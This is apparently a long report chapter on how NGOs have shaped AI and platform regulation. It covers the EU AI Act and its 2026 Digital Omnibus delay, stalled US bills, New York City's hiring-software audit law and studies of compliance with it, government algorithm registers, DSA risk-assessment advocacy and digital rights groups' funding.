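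Three more years of campaigning changed the ban very little. The draft let police search for suspects in 32 types of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act cut the list to 16 types and raised the threshold to four years. It also requires an impact assessment and registration before use, although police can start without registering in an emergency. Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live identification but gave it up in the trilogues.

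Other institutions had their own reasons to want the ban. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people in public places from their faces, walk or voice, and for a ban on most emotion recognition. The European Parliament passed a resolution against biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing that October, and in November Germany's new governing coalition promised to oppose biometric recognition in public. Dutch legislators already knew from the childcare benefits scandal, over which their government had resigned in January 2021, that a risk score can ruin families.

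Popular support is harder to find. NGOs also tried to gather a million signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, which would have obliged the Commission to respond to their proposed ban, but they collected fewer than 100,000. Signing a petition takes little effort, so Olson's problem of large groups cannot fully explain the shortfall. Most Europeans had probably never heard of the initiative or were not worried about the issue.

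### Why governments wanted the exemptions

Member states had reasons for the exemptions that did not depend on lobbying. The EU's founding treaty makes national security each state's sole responsibility, and governments rarely give up such powers. The Council put the blanket exemption in its position in December 2022, a year before the deal, although ECNL says that negotiators introduced it in the last stages of the trilogues. NGOs therefore had time to fight it, and lost. France, which hosted the 2024 Olympics, had passed a law in 2023 allowing software to analyse camera footage of crowds for security threats.

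Amnesty International attributes the self-classification rule to "heavy industry lobbying". Companies did lobby for a narrower high-risk category, and *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to EU officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk. But the Council also wanted some filter so that, for example, a program that only sorts incoming documents would not face the same duties as one that decides who gets a loan. Parliament's version also contained a filter, and its legal service criticised the negotiated draft.

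The final exemption in Article 6(3) is narrower than the NGO accounts suggest. A system on the high-risk list stays high-risk if it profiles individuals, so a program that scores job applicants cannot use the exemption. Makers must also register exempted systems, which gives outsiders a record to check. ECNL still worries that national authorities will lack the staff to check exempted systems.

### Who got meetings, and who writes the standards

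Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Meetings give access but may not lead to influence. NGOs won the impact assessment despite having far fewer meetings, mainly through Parliament, where members publish amendments and need allies. ECNL says that rights groups had little chance to contribute in the Council and the trilogues, and that business lobbyists and security services had great influence over the Act.

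*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) compared what different groups told the Commission in its public consultations. Every type of group supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's drawbacks and preferred looser rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries. Industry and NGOs were therefore arguing mostly over how strict the law should be. It is hard to credit NGOs with the AI Act as a whole, because the Commission had promised a law and would very probably have proposed one without their pressure. Their influence can be seen only in particular clauses.

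Technical standards still have to supply much of the detail. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for instance, but does not set an error rate. Companies that follow an official "harmonised standard" are presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what the law means in practice. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their members are national standards organisations.

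NGOs have little influence in the committees that write the standards. EU rules let a few recognised European organisations, which represent consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, take part and receive funding, but not vote. Other NGOs must join through a national delegation and send staff to technical meetings for years. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing the AI standards, and civil society 9%. Industry has much of the relevant expertise because its engineers know how to test software, but they have no special authority on questions of rights, such as how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in a benefits system.

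The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), they had by then published only one standard, on how AI providers should manage quality.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission used the missing standards to justify postponing the Act. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One half covers the AI Act and the other mainly data protection.

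The AI half took effect on 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council had reached a deal on 7 May, after talks broke down in April, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, policing and welfare now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices has until August 2028.

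The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Governments also had an economic motive. The Council of the EU's press release on final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe and traces it to the leaders' 2024 call for a "simplification revolution". The delay came from a process in which NGOs had little say, and it gave companies 16 more months without the duties, though nothing suggests that companies deliberately delayed the standards.

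The new law postpones the impact assessment, the coalition's clearest gain, along with other duties. It also lets organisations refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the analysis, which saves work but could encourage them to treat the two assessments as the same. Employers and other users of AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.

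Legislators preserved two of the protections that NGOs had defended. They dropped the Commission's plan to end the registration of systems whose makers declare them exempt, and kept a simplified procedure, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). They also restored a rule that companies may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias only where strictly necessary, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The EU's data protection authorities had also recommended keeping both protections, so it is hard to say whose advice influenced legislators.

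The Omnibus also added two bans, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The immediate cause was a scandal in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made millions of sexualised deepfakes within days. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reports that the scandal made the issue a central aim of the negotiations. Specialists had long wanted the law to depend on whether the person shown had consented, and the first ban does. This closely matches Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a proposal already exists when a crisis arrives. The bans became law about seven months after the scandal, while more than three years of campaigning against biometric surveillance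 produced a ban with large exceptions.

Opinions on the result differ. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that industrial machinery would largely escape AI oversight, and that the Commission could later remove other products without new legislation. The final text allows such removals only where other EU rules protect people at least as well. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry thought the changes were too slow, while digital rights groups thought they went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly bought time.

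Raposo is largely right about the text, because most of the high-risk duties are intact. But because of the postponement, someone whom a hiring program rejects in early 2027 will not benefit from duties that start that December. A second postponement would be easier to justify if the remaining standards are still missing in late 2027.

The data half is not yet law. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this position would open up personal data for training AI and weaken data protection. The privacy NGO noyb called this "digital expropriation" in its *AI* (2026). The Commission's proposal would also loosen the limit on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR while the field's newest rule is on hold. That limit is the oldest rule in the field and goes back to France's law of 1978. The proposal would let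 a company use a fully automated decision to conclude a contract even where a person could have made that decision.

### American bills that stalled

In the United States, NGOs have supported a comparable law since 2019. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act that April. It would require large companies to assess the effects of automated systems used for important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and credit, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. Later versions added a public database of summaries. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress has never passed it. The latest version will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

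Only a few per cent of bills in Congress become law, so a bill's failure is little evidence that the campaign for it was weak. In the EU, only the Commission can propose most legislation, and it usually proposes what it expects to pass. NGOs in Brussels were therefore trying to improve a law that was coming anyway, while those in Washington had to persuade Congress to act at all. Any comparison has to account for this difference before crediting European NGOs with better campaigning.

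States and cities have gone further than Congress. New York City passed a law on hiring software in 2021, and in May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. Colorado's law required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other matters, and to assess the effects of their systems. Consumer and civil rights groups supported it. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked legislators to revise it before its February 2026 effective date.

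Technology companies then lobbied for changes, and in August 2025 the legislature met in a special session to consider them. Consumer groups, unions and companies could not agree on who should be liable when a system discriminates. Legislators gave up on a rewrite and moved the starting date to 30 June 2026, more than two years after the governor signed the law. In December 2025 President Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in an executive order against state AI laws. The case shows that the first state to pass such a law can face pressure from companies that fear other states will copy it.

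NGOs have had more success in blocking a federal ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban from a budget bill. Civil society groups campaigned against the ban, but so did 40 state attorneys general and several Republican governors, who wanted to protect their own powers. Given this opposition, the Senate might have removed the ban even without the NGOs.

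### Britain's unanswered report

The UK has no general AI law. In 2025 Parliament loosened the limits on automated decisions that the UK had inherited from the GDPR, despite objections from privacy groups. In autumn 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, published a report on human rights and the regulation of AI. It warned that AI systems "further entrench and compound discrimination" and named equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy as three principles for protecting people.

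The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December. Nine NGOs and a Cambridge University research centre protested the delay to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They asked for an AI bill that would place duties on everyone from developers to users, ban uses incompatible with human rights, set up an independent regulator, ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and contain no exemptions that weaken protection.

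The last two requests are in tension, because ratifying the treaty would not give the NGOs the law without exemptions that they want. ECNL complained in 2024 that the treaty had a broad exemption for national security, much like the one in the EU AI Act. The letter is also an example of how NGOs often follow official bodies as well as lead them. The NGOs had raised discrimination by welfare and asylum software before the committee reported, but they now use its findings to press the government, because ministers are expected to answer a parliamentary committee and can ignore a letter from a charity. Late replies are common in British politics, and a late reply is not by itself a refusal.

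### Frontier AI

Some of the strongest early calls for rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, came from the companies that build it. The Future of Life Institute, an NGO, published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged US senators to license the most powerful models. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. NGOs now ask for more than most executives do. In September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide halt, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations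 and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would stop all companies, whereas licensing would let the leading ones keep building and might keep out smaller rivals. If a government regulates frontier AI, researchers will find it harder to credit NGOs than they did with impact assessments, because the industry will have asked for some of the same rules.

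## Compliance studies: what happened after rules took effect

The EU and Colorado postponed the main duties of their AI laws, so evidence on how companies respond to such rules has to come from elsewhere. New York City has the longest record. It set up a task force in 2018 on the algorithms its agencies use, and since July 2023 it has required employers to commission bias audits of some hiring software. Academics, NGOs and state auditors have examined the results.

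### A task force without a list of algorithms

In August 2017 New York City Council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of algorithms they use to make decisions about people. The council instead passed a law creating a task force. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) quotes the law's definition of an automated decision system, which covered any computerised algorithm that agencies use "to make or assist in making decisions". Under the law, the task force was to survey these systems and consider how people could obtain an explanation of a decision. The law did not apply to private companies.

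The mayor appointed the task force in May 2018. Its members included city officials, academics and Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, but the city never gave them a list of the systems its agencies used. In April 2019 two of the academics, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, warned the council that the task force could not do its job without that information. The task force's November 2019 report recommended a central office to oversee algorithms but contained no inventory of them.

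In a "shadow report" the following month, AI Now blamed the city for withholding information and proposed stronger rules. AI Now had a stake in the argument because one of its founders had sat on the task force, but Stoyanovich and Barocas had publicly made the same complaint months earlier. The mayor had already made the city's main reform in November, creating the post of algorithms officer on the day the task force reported, so the shadow report did not cause it.

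### How the hiring law narrowed

Council member Laurie Cumbo introduced a bill on hiring software in early 2020. The council narrowed the duty it imposed before passing it in late 2021 as Local Law 144. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed the duty further when it wrote the detailed rules.

| | Bill, 2020 | Law, 2021 | Rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
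| Who must arrange an audit | Companies that sell the software | Employers and employment agencies that use it | No change |
| Which software counts | Tools that automatically filter candidates | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Only tools whose score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion |
| What the audit tests | Compliance with employment discrimination law in general | Effects by sex, race and ethnicity | The same, including combinations of sex and race |

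The rules added a requirement that auditors report results for groups such as Black women, the kind of breakdown Gender Shades had used. But the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the 2021 version as too weak, partly because the audits did not have to cover disability.

The definition of "substantially" matters most. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions, an interview 30% and experience 30%, the employer needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer needs one, although the score still affects nearly as many decisions. Employers using the same software can therefore have different duties to their applicants.

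Both sides tried to influence the rules. In an October 2022 comment published in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one participant asked the agency to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition. The agency could not delete words that the council had enacted, but it could decide when a tool "substantially" assists a decision. NGOs also commented, including Data & Society in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The agency had its own reasons to be cautious. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

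The audit is a simple calculation. The auditor divides the software's selection rate for each group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the software advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.76. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may call for investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 and keep using the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

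### Searching employers' websites

Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, about six months later than planned. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched that autumn for the audits and notices of 391 employers, to test what a job seeker could find. The researchers drew these employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers.

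Each student had an hour of training and then spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers told students to record anything that might be relevant, and later discarded documents that were not audits or notices under the law. Consumer Reports, an NGO, also emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. The 26 replies led to two more audits.

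| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and employers put the documents in different places, such as the page footer or a careers FAQ. None of the audits explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even applicants who understood an audit had few options, because the law lets them ask for another form of assessment but does not generally require employers to offer one.

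The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the figures may not hold for shop or warehouse jobs. The students also submitted no applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and then posted it on an obscure page or chosen not to publish it.

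Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published audits. If the law covered only 20 of them, 70% had complied with the audit requirement, but if it covered 200, only 7% had. Outsiders have no way to find out how many employers the law covered, so the count is consistent with either a fairly successful law or an almost complete failure. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

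Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the Cornell researchers' files had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

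An employer may decide that breaking the city's law is financially safer than obeying it, because a published ratio of 0.76 could help people suing for discrimination. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The published audits also leave out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, which mostly affects Indigenous applicants.

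*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 audits by early November 2024, compared with the 19 that the Cornell researchers found in the law's first month. Some of the increase probably comes from a longer and more thorough search.

The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. It is unclear whether this made its hiring fairer, because nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters.

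### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 audit judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the enforcing agency. In one case, the auditor was told to complain to the employer.

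The agency received two complaints about hiring software in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). If real complaints were misrouted as often as the test calls, people made about eight attempts to complain in two years, so misrouting cannot explain most of the shortage of complaints. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and those who do cannot tell whether the law covers the employer.

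The agency also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, such as flaws in the data or doubts about the auditor's independence. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. Those lists contained only employers that had published something, so an employer that had published nothing was less likely to be reviewed than one that had tried to comply.

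In its response, the agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check that companies repeat their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because an agency that waits for complaints will find little evidence of violations that applicants cannot see.

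### A more active regulator in 2026

In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani put Samuel Levine, who had defended the NYU Ad Observatory against Facebook while at the FTC, in charge of the agency. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

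The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) concern matters such as hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and abusive employment agencies. None falls under Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software.

Council members want to go further. In May 2026 Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside the agency with its own complaints portal, and in October the council held a hearing on a larger package of AI bills. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections that broad definitions would cover routine office software and that the city should settle its standards before it enforces them. The first objection has some force, since a definition that covers every spreadsheet would overwhelm a small agency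 with paperwork. But Local Law 144 shows the problem with the opposite choice, because its definition depends so heavily on employers' own accounts of their hiring that nobody outside can apply it.

The council set no minimum impact ratio, so pressure to fix a biased tool depended largely on federal discrimination law, and that pressure has weakened. Burrows (2026), who chaired the federal agency that enforces that law, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the part that deals with unequal results. If the pressure weakens further, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad audit, but also less reason to replace the software.

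### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, information New York's task force never received. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, traces the early registers to Amsterdam, Helsinki, Ontario and several French cities. The review collected more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments and drew on interviews with officials and civil society. It found that most impact assessments were internal exercises that did not seriously involve the people affected, and that agencies often kept them private. Its sample was mostly European and North American, and AI Now had promoted the kind of policy under review.

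National registers followed, but auditors found them far from complete. The Netherlands opened a voluntary register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had told it about 433 AI systems, including experiments. Only 5% of them, or about 22, were in the register.

Britain published a standard form for describing algorithms in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the public register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Government bodies had already reported 74 AI uses in operation in a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023. The survey and the register cover different bodies and different kinds of software, so the two figures do not give a completion rate, but the register was clearly missing a lot. The Public Law Project, a legal charity,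 had started its own list in February 2023, relying partly on freedom-of-information requests. It began with about 40 tools, far more than the official register held at the time. Both national registers have grown since these counts.

New York City now requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and the March 2026 list was the longest yet, but agencies decide what to report. A follow-up by the State Comptroller found that in April 2026 the city still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The council had ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, with power to assess tools and take complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more, and the council was still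 trying to get the list its 2018 task force had asked for.

Registers have the same weakness as Local Law 144, because a missing entry can mean either that an agency has no algorithm or that it failed to report one. Public bodies are easier to check, though, because a national audit office can demand an answer from every ministry and compare the replies with the register, as the Dutch auditors did.

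### Frameworks and implementation in 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Regional researchers collected more than 68,000 data points on national policies, scoring factors such as whether a policy is binding and has a budget and a body to carry it out. About 126 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was only about 35 out of 100.

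Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks, and for 45% of those in the Global South. Fewer than one in five countries require the government to disclose its algorithms, and only 28 countries have independent oversight bodies. In the Global South, 22% of active frameworks were binding, compared with 58% in the North. The report's forewords attribute much of this difference to money, technical capacity and the weak bargaining position of countries that depend on foreign technology.

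The 55% measures signs of activity, such as a budget or a monitoring plan, and does not show that anybody received better treatment. It may also be too low in countries that publish little, because researchers cannot count programmes they cannot see. In the index, the EU AI Act accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained since the index's first edition. The data stop in September 2025, before the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so much of that gain had still not taken effect at the end of 2026.

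*The Illusion of Governance* (2026), an essay by the international NGO network Forus, argues that civil society fills the gap between law and practice. It cites local groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that help displaced people challenge aid decisions. Evidence from New York supports a narrower version of this claim. NGOs and academics located the audits and showed how little the public could learn, but they had no power to make employers respond.

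### What the better-performing rules share

The most useful comparison is between two rules that the same New York agency enforces. One requires food delivery platforms to pay couriers a minimum rate and report to the agency every month. Gibson Dunn reports that in January 2026 the agency announced a settlement of more than $5 million with several platforms, one of which agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 couriers. That rule brought workers money, while the other, which the agency enforced with the same kind of staff and the same limited budget, led to two complaints.

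That contrast, together with the EU's experience with platforms, points to a few features that seem to help:

- Outsiders can tell who must comply. The DSA's strictest duties depend on a platform's number of users, which the Commission can check. Local Law 144 depends on the weight an employer privately gives a score. The EU AI Act's register of exempted systems is another solution, but it has yet to be tested.
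- Information goes to one place in a common format. The DSA database let researchers check platforms' own reports, whereas New York's employers post audits on their own websites.
- The regulator receives data without waiting for a victim. Couriers' pay records reach the agency every month, whereas rejected applicants have to discover the problem themselves.
- A bad result has consequences. A platform that underpays couriers owes them the difference, while an employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 only has to publish it. Since January 2026 Illinois has combined notice to workers with a ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment, according to Nelson Mullins (2026), but that rule is too new to judge.

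These features are plausible causes of success, but the evidence is thin. Couriers had an organised campaign behind them and knew when their pay was short, so their law might have worked better even with a weaker design. The DSA's largest platforms are a few dozen rich companies with legal departments, whereas New York has many thousands of employers. The main field study of Local Law 144 ended four months after enforcement began, and the published audits can't show whether the law achieved its purpose of making hiring less discriminatory. A better test would be to send applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex to employers in New York and in a similar city without such a law, before and after the rules change. Researchers could do this with the council's new bills if they collected the first round of results before any of the bills took effect.

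## Interviews and surveys: money, access and political pressure

Researchers can use interviews to learn why an NGO sues a company instead of writing to it, or which groups never get a meeting. They could not learn this by counting the audits that New York employers posted. Interviews are good evidence of motive and access, because NGO staff know their own reasons and remember who invited them, but they are much weaker evidence of influence.

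EFF's *The DSA Human Rights Alliance*, for example, says that EU policymakers took many of a coalition's suggestions into account in the final DSA, but does not list the suggestions. If a coalition made 20 suggestions and the Commission had already settled on 12 of them, the coalition could truthfully report that most of its suggestions became law, even if no official read its submission. NGOs also have to show results to their funders, which gives them a reason to count such cases as successes. ECNL's claim about impact assessments in the EU AI Act deserves more weight, because dated drafts support it.

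Siapera and Farries interviewed senior staff at five leading European digital rights organisations in March and April 2024. One said that the DSA's rules on transparency and auditing gave NGOs "a work remit", and that some of the push for transparency was about civil society wanting "a piece of the pie". This admission is easier to believe because it embarrasses the speaker's own side, but it is only one person's view. One of the two researchers had been a director at a digital rights organisation, which probably helped them to get frank answers but may also have shaped their questions.

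### Six ways to influence a platform's risk assessment

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" their services create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and victims of gender-based violence. Article 35 requires companies to reduce those risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" means, such as changing a ranking algorithm. Companies first decide what counts as a risk, and outside auditors and the Commission then review their decisions. Because the wording is open to interpretation, NGOs see a chance to shape its meaning.

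Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, in *Who speaks and who is heard* (2026), asked how they try. The two held a one-day workshop in Paris in April 2025 with 14 people, including NGO staff, researchers, a journalist and a union organiser for content moderators. Correia de Carvalho and a colleague, Claire Stravato Emes, also carried out 21 interviews, three of them with workshop participants. The study focused on people whose work involved online hate and harassment, so groups that work on elections or child safety might answer differently. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin identified six strategies.

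| Strategy | What people gained | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Evidence for lawsuits, complaints and press work | The Commission prefers large quantitative studies, which few groups can produce |
| Lobbying platforms | Some information about company policies | Contacts were too junior to change much, and companies asked for research but never followed up |
| Lobbying regulators | Well-connected groups thought it worked | Regulators gave little feedback, and other groups struggled to get access |
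| Strategic litigation | Binding orders and press attention | High costs, and the risk of a ruling that sets the cause back |
| Complaints to regulators | Small, concrete changes at low cost | Regulators decide whether to act |
| Public and media campaigns | Replies from officials and companies that had ignored private approaches | One participant thought that shaming companies had become less effective |

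Participants considered litigation one of the most promising strategies and lobbying platforms one of the least useful. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch NGO Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands make a chronological feed their default. No participant reported a comparable result from meetings with a platform. Two of the participating organisations specialise in lawsuits, which may have made the group more optimistic about litigation, but the court cases over SyRI and Robodebt also support their view.

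Lawsuits can enforce Articles 34 and 35 only indirectly. Legal experts generally agree that individuals cannot sue under these articles, because the articles leave companies and regulators so much discretion. NGOs therefore sue under more precise articles, such as the one on recommendation settings, and cite Articles 34 and 35 to explain what harm the law is meant to prevent.

Some participants said that platforms had become less responsive since the DSA took effect. Companies may fear that anything they tell an NGO will turn up in a complaint. Participants also blamed the second Trump administration's hostility to content moderation. Both explanations fit the timing, so the interviews are not enough to tell them apart. If fear of complaints is the reason, the DSA has weakened the informal contacts that NGOs used before it existed.

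Complaints are mixed evidence of NGO influence. In February 2024 EDRi, Global Witness and two other groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by sensitive traits. The Commission questioned the company within weeks, and LinkedIn withdrew the feature in June, very likely because of the complaint. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin also mention Temu, the shopping platform, which the Commission placed under the strictest DSA rules after a complaint by the consumer organisation BEUC. But Temu already had more than 45 million users in the EU, so the Commission would have had to apply those rules anyway.

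### Who gets into the room

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin sort the obstacles using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory that people can take part as equals only if three conditions hold.

- Resources. Groups need money, time, legal knowledge and often good English. Most events take place in Brussels or nearby, which makes them expensive for groups in southern and eastern Europe.
- Representation. Organisers have to think of a group as relevant before they invite it. The moderators' organiser said that regulators did not tend to invite moderators to consultations, although moderators know better than most people how removal works.
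- Recognition. Those who get in also need a fair hearing. Several participants never learned what the Commission had done with their submissions, and some suspected it of picking the research that suited its plans.

A small network gets most of the access. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) organises a coalition, and one interviewee said of groups outside it, "if they're not part of the CDT Coordination Group, they're not existing". A well-connected researcher recalled an open letter about the DSA that some 19 Romanian organisations published after their country's elections. The researcher did not recognise any of the organisations' names.

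The Commission's preference for numbers is understandable, because a fine has to survive a platform's appeal. But it favours groups that can afford data analysis, and platforms restrict access to the data. Organisations that work with victims of abuse mostly have testimony, which one NGO employee said the Commission had dismissed as anecdotal.

In Scandinavia, the gap is between digital rights groups and migrant support groups. Andreeva Eneva and Mora-Gámez (2025), in *Civil society and the (im)possibilities of algorithmic contestation in migration governance*, studied how NGOs in Sweden and Norway respond to the automated systems that migration authorities use. The digital rights groups defended privacy as something everyone needs, and had little practical contact with migrants. Migrant support groups were busy with more urgent needs, such as legal status and housing. Few people worked on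 the overlap between digital rights and migration, and few Scandinavian groups had joined the international coalitions that do. Andreeva Eneva and Mora-Gámez link this partly to high trust in the state and a habit of negotiating with it.

This evidence comes from interviews with only four people, too few to support conclusions about two countries, but it is worth following up. It is consistent with the EU AI Act, where NGOs' demands on migration did worse than most. Governments' determination to control borders probably explains more of that defeat than weak opposition does.

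### Who pays for digital rights work

Foundations provide most of the funding for digital rights organisations, at least among those that publish a breakdown. The table draws on EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), provisional figures in Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances*, and the unaudited 2024 accounts of CDT in the United States.

| | EDRi, 2025 | Bits of Freedom, 2025 | CDT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
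| Income | €2.47 million | €1.82 million | $10.5 million |
| Foundations | 72% | 59% | 56% |
| Companies | 17% | 3% | 24% |
| Individuals | 2% | 26% | 3% |
| Other, such as member fees, projects and events | 9% | 12% | 17% |

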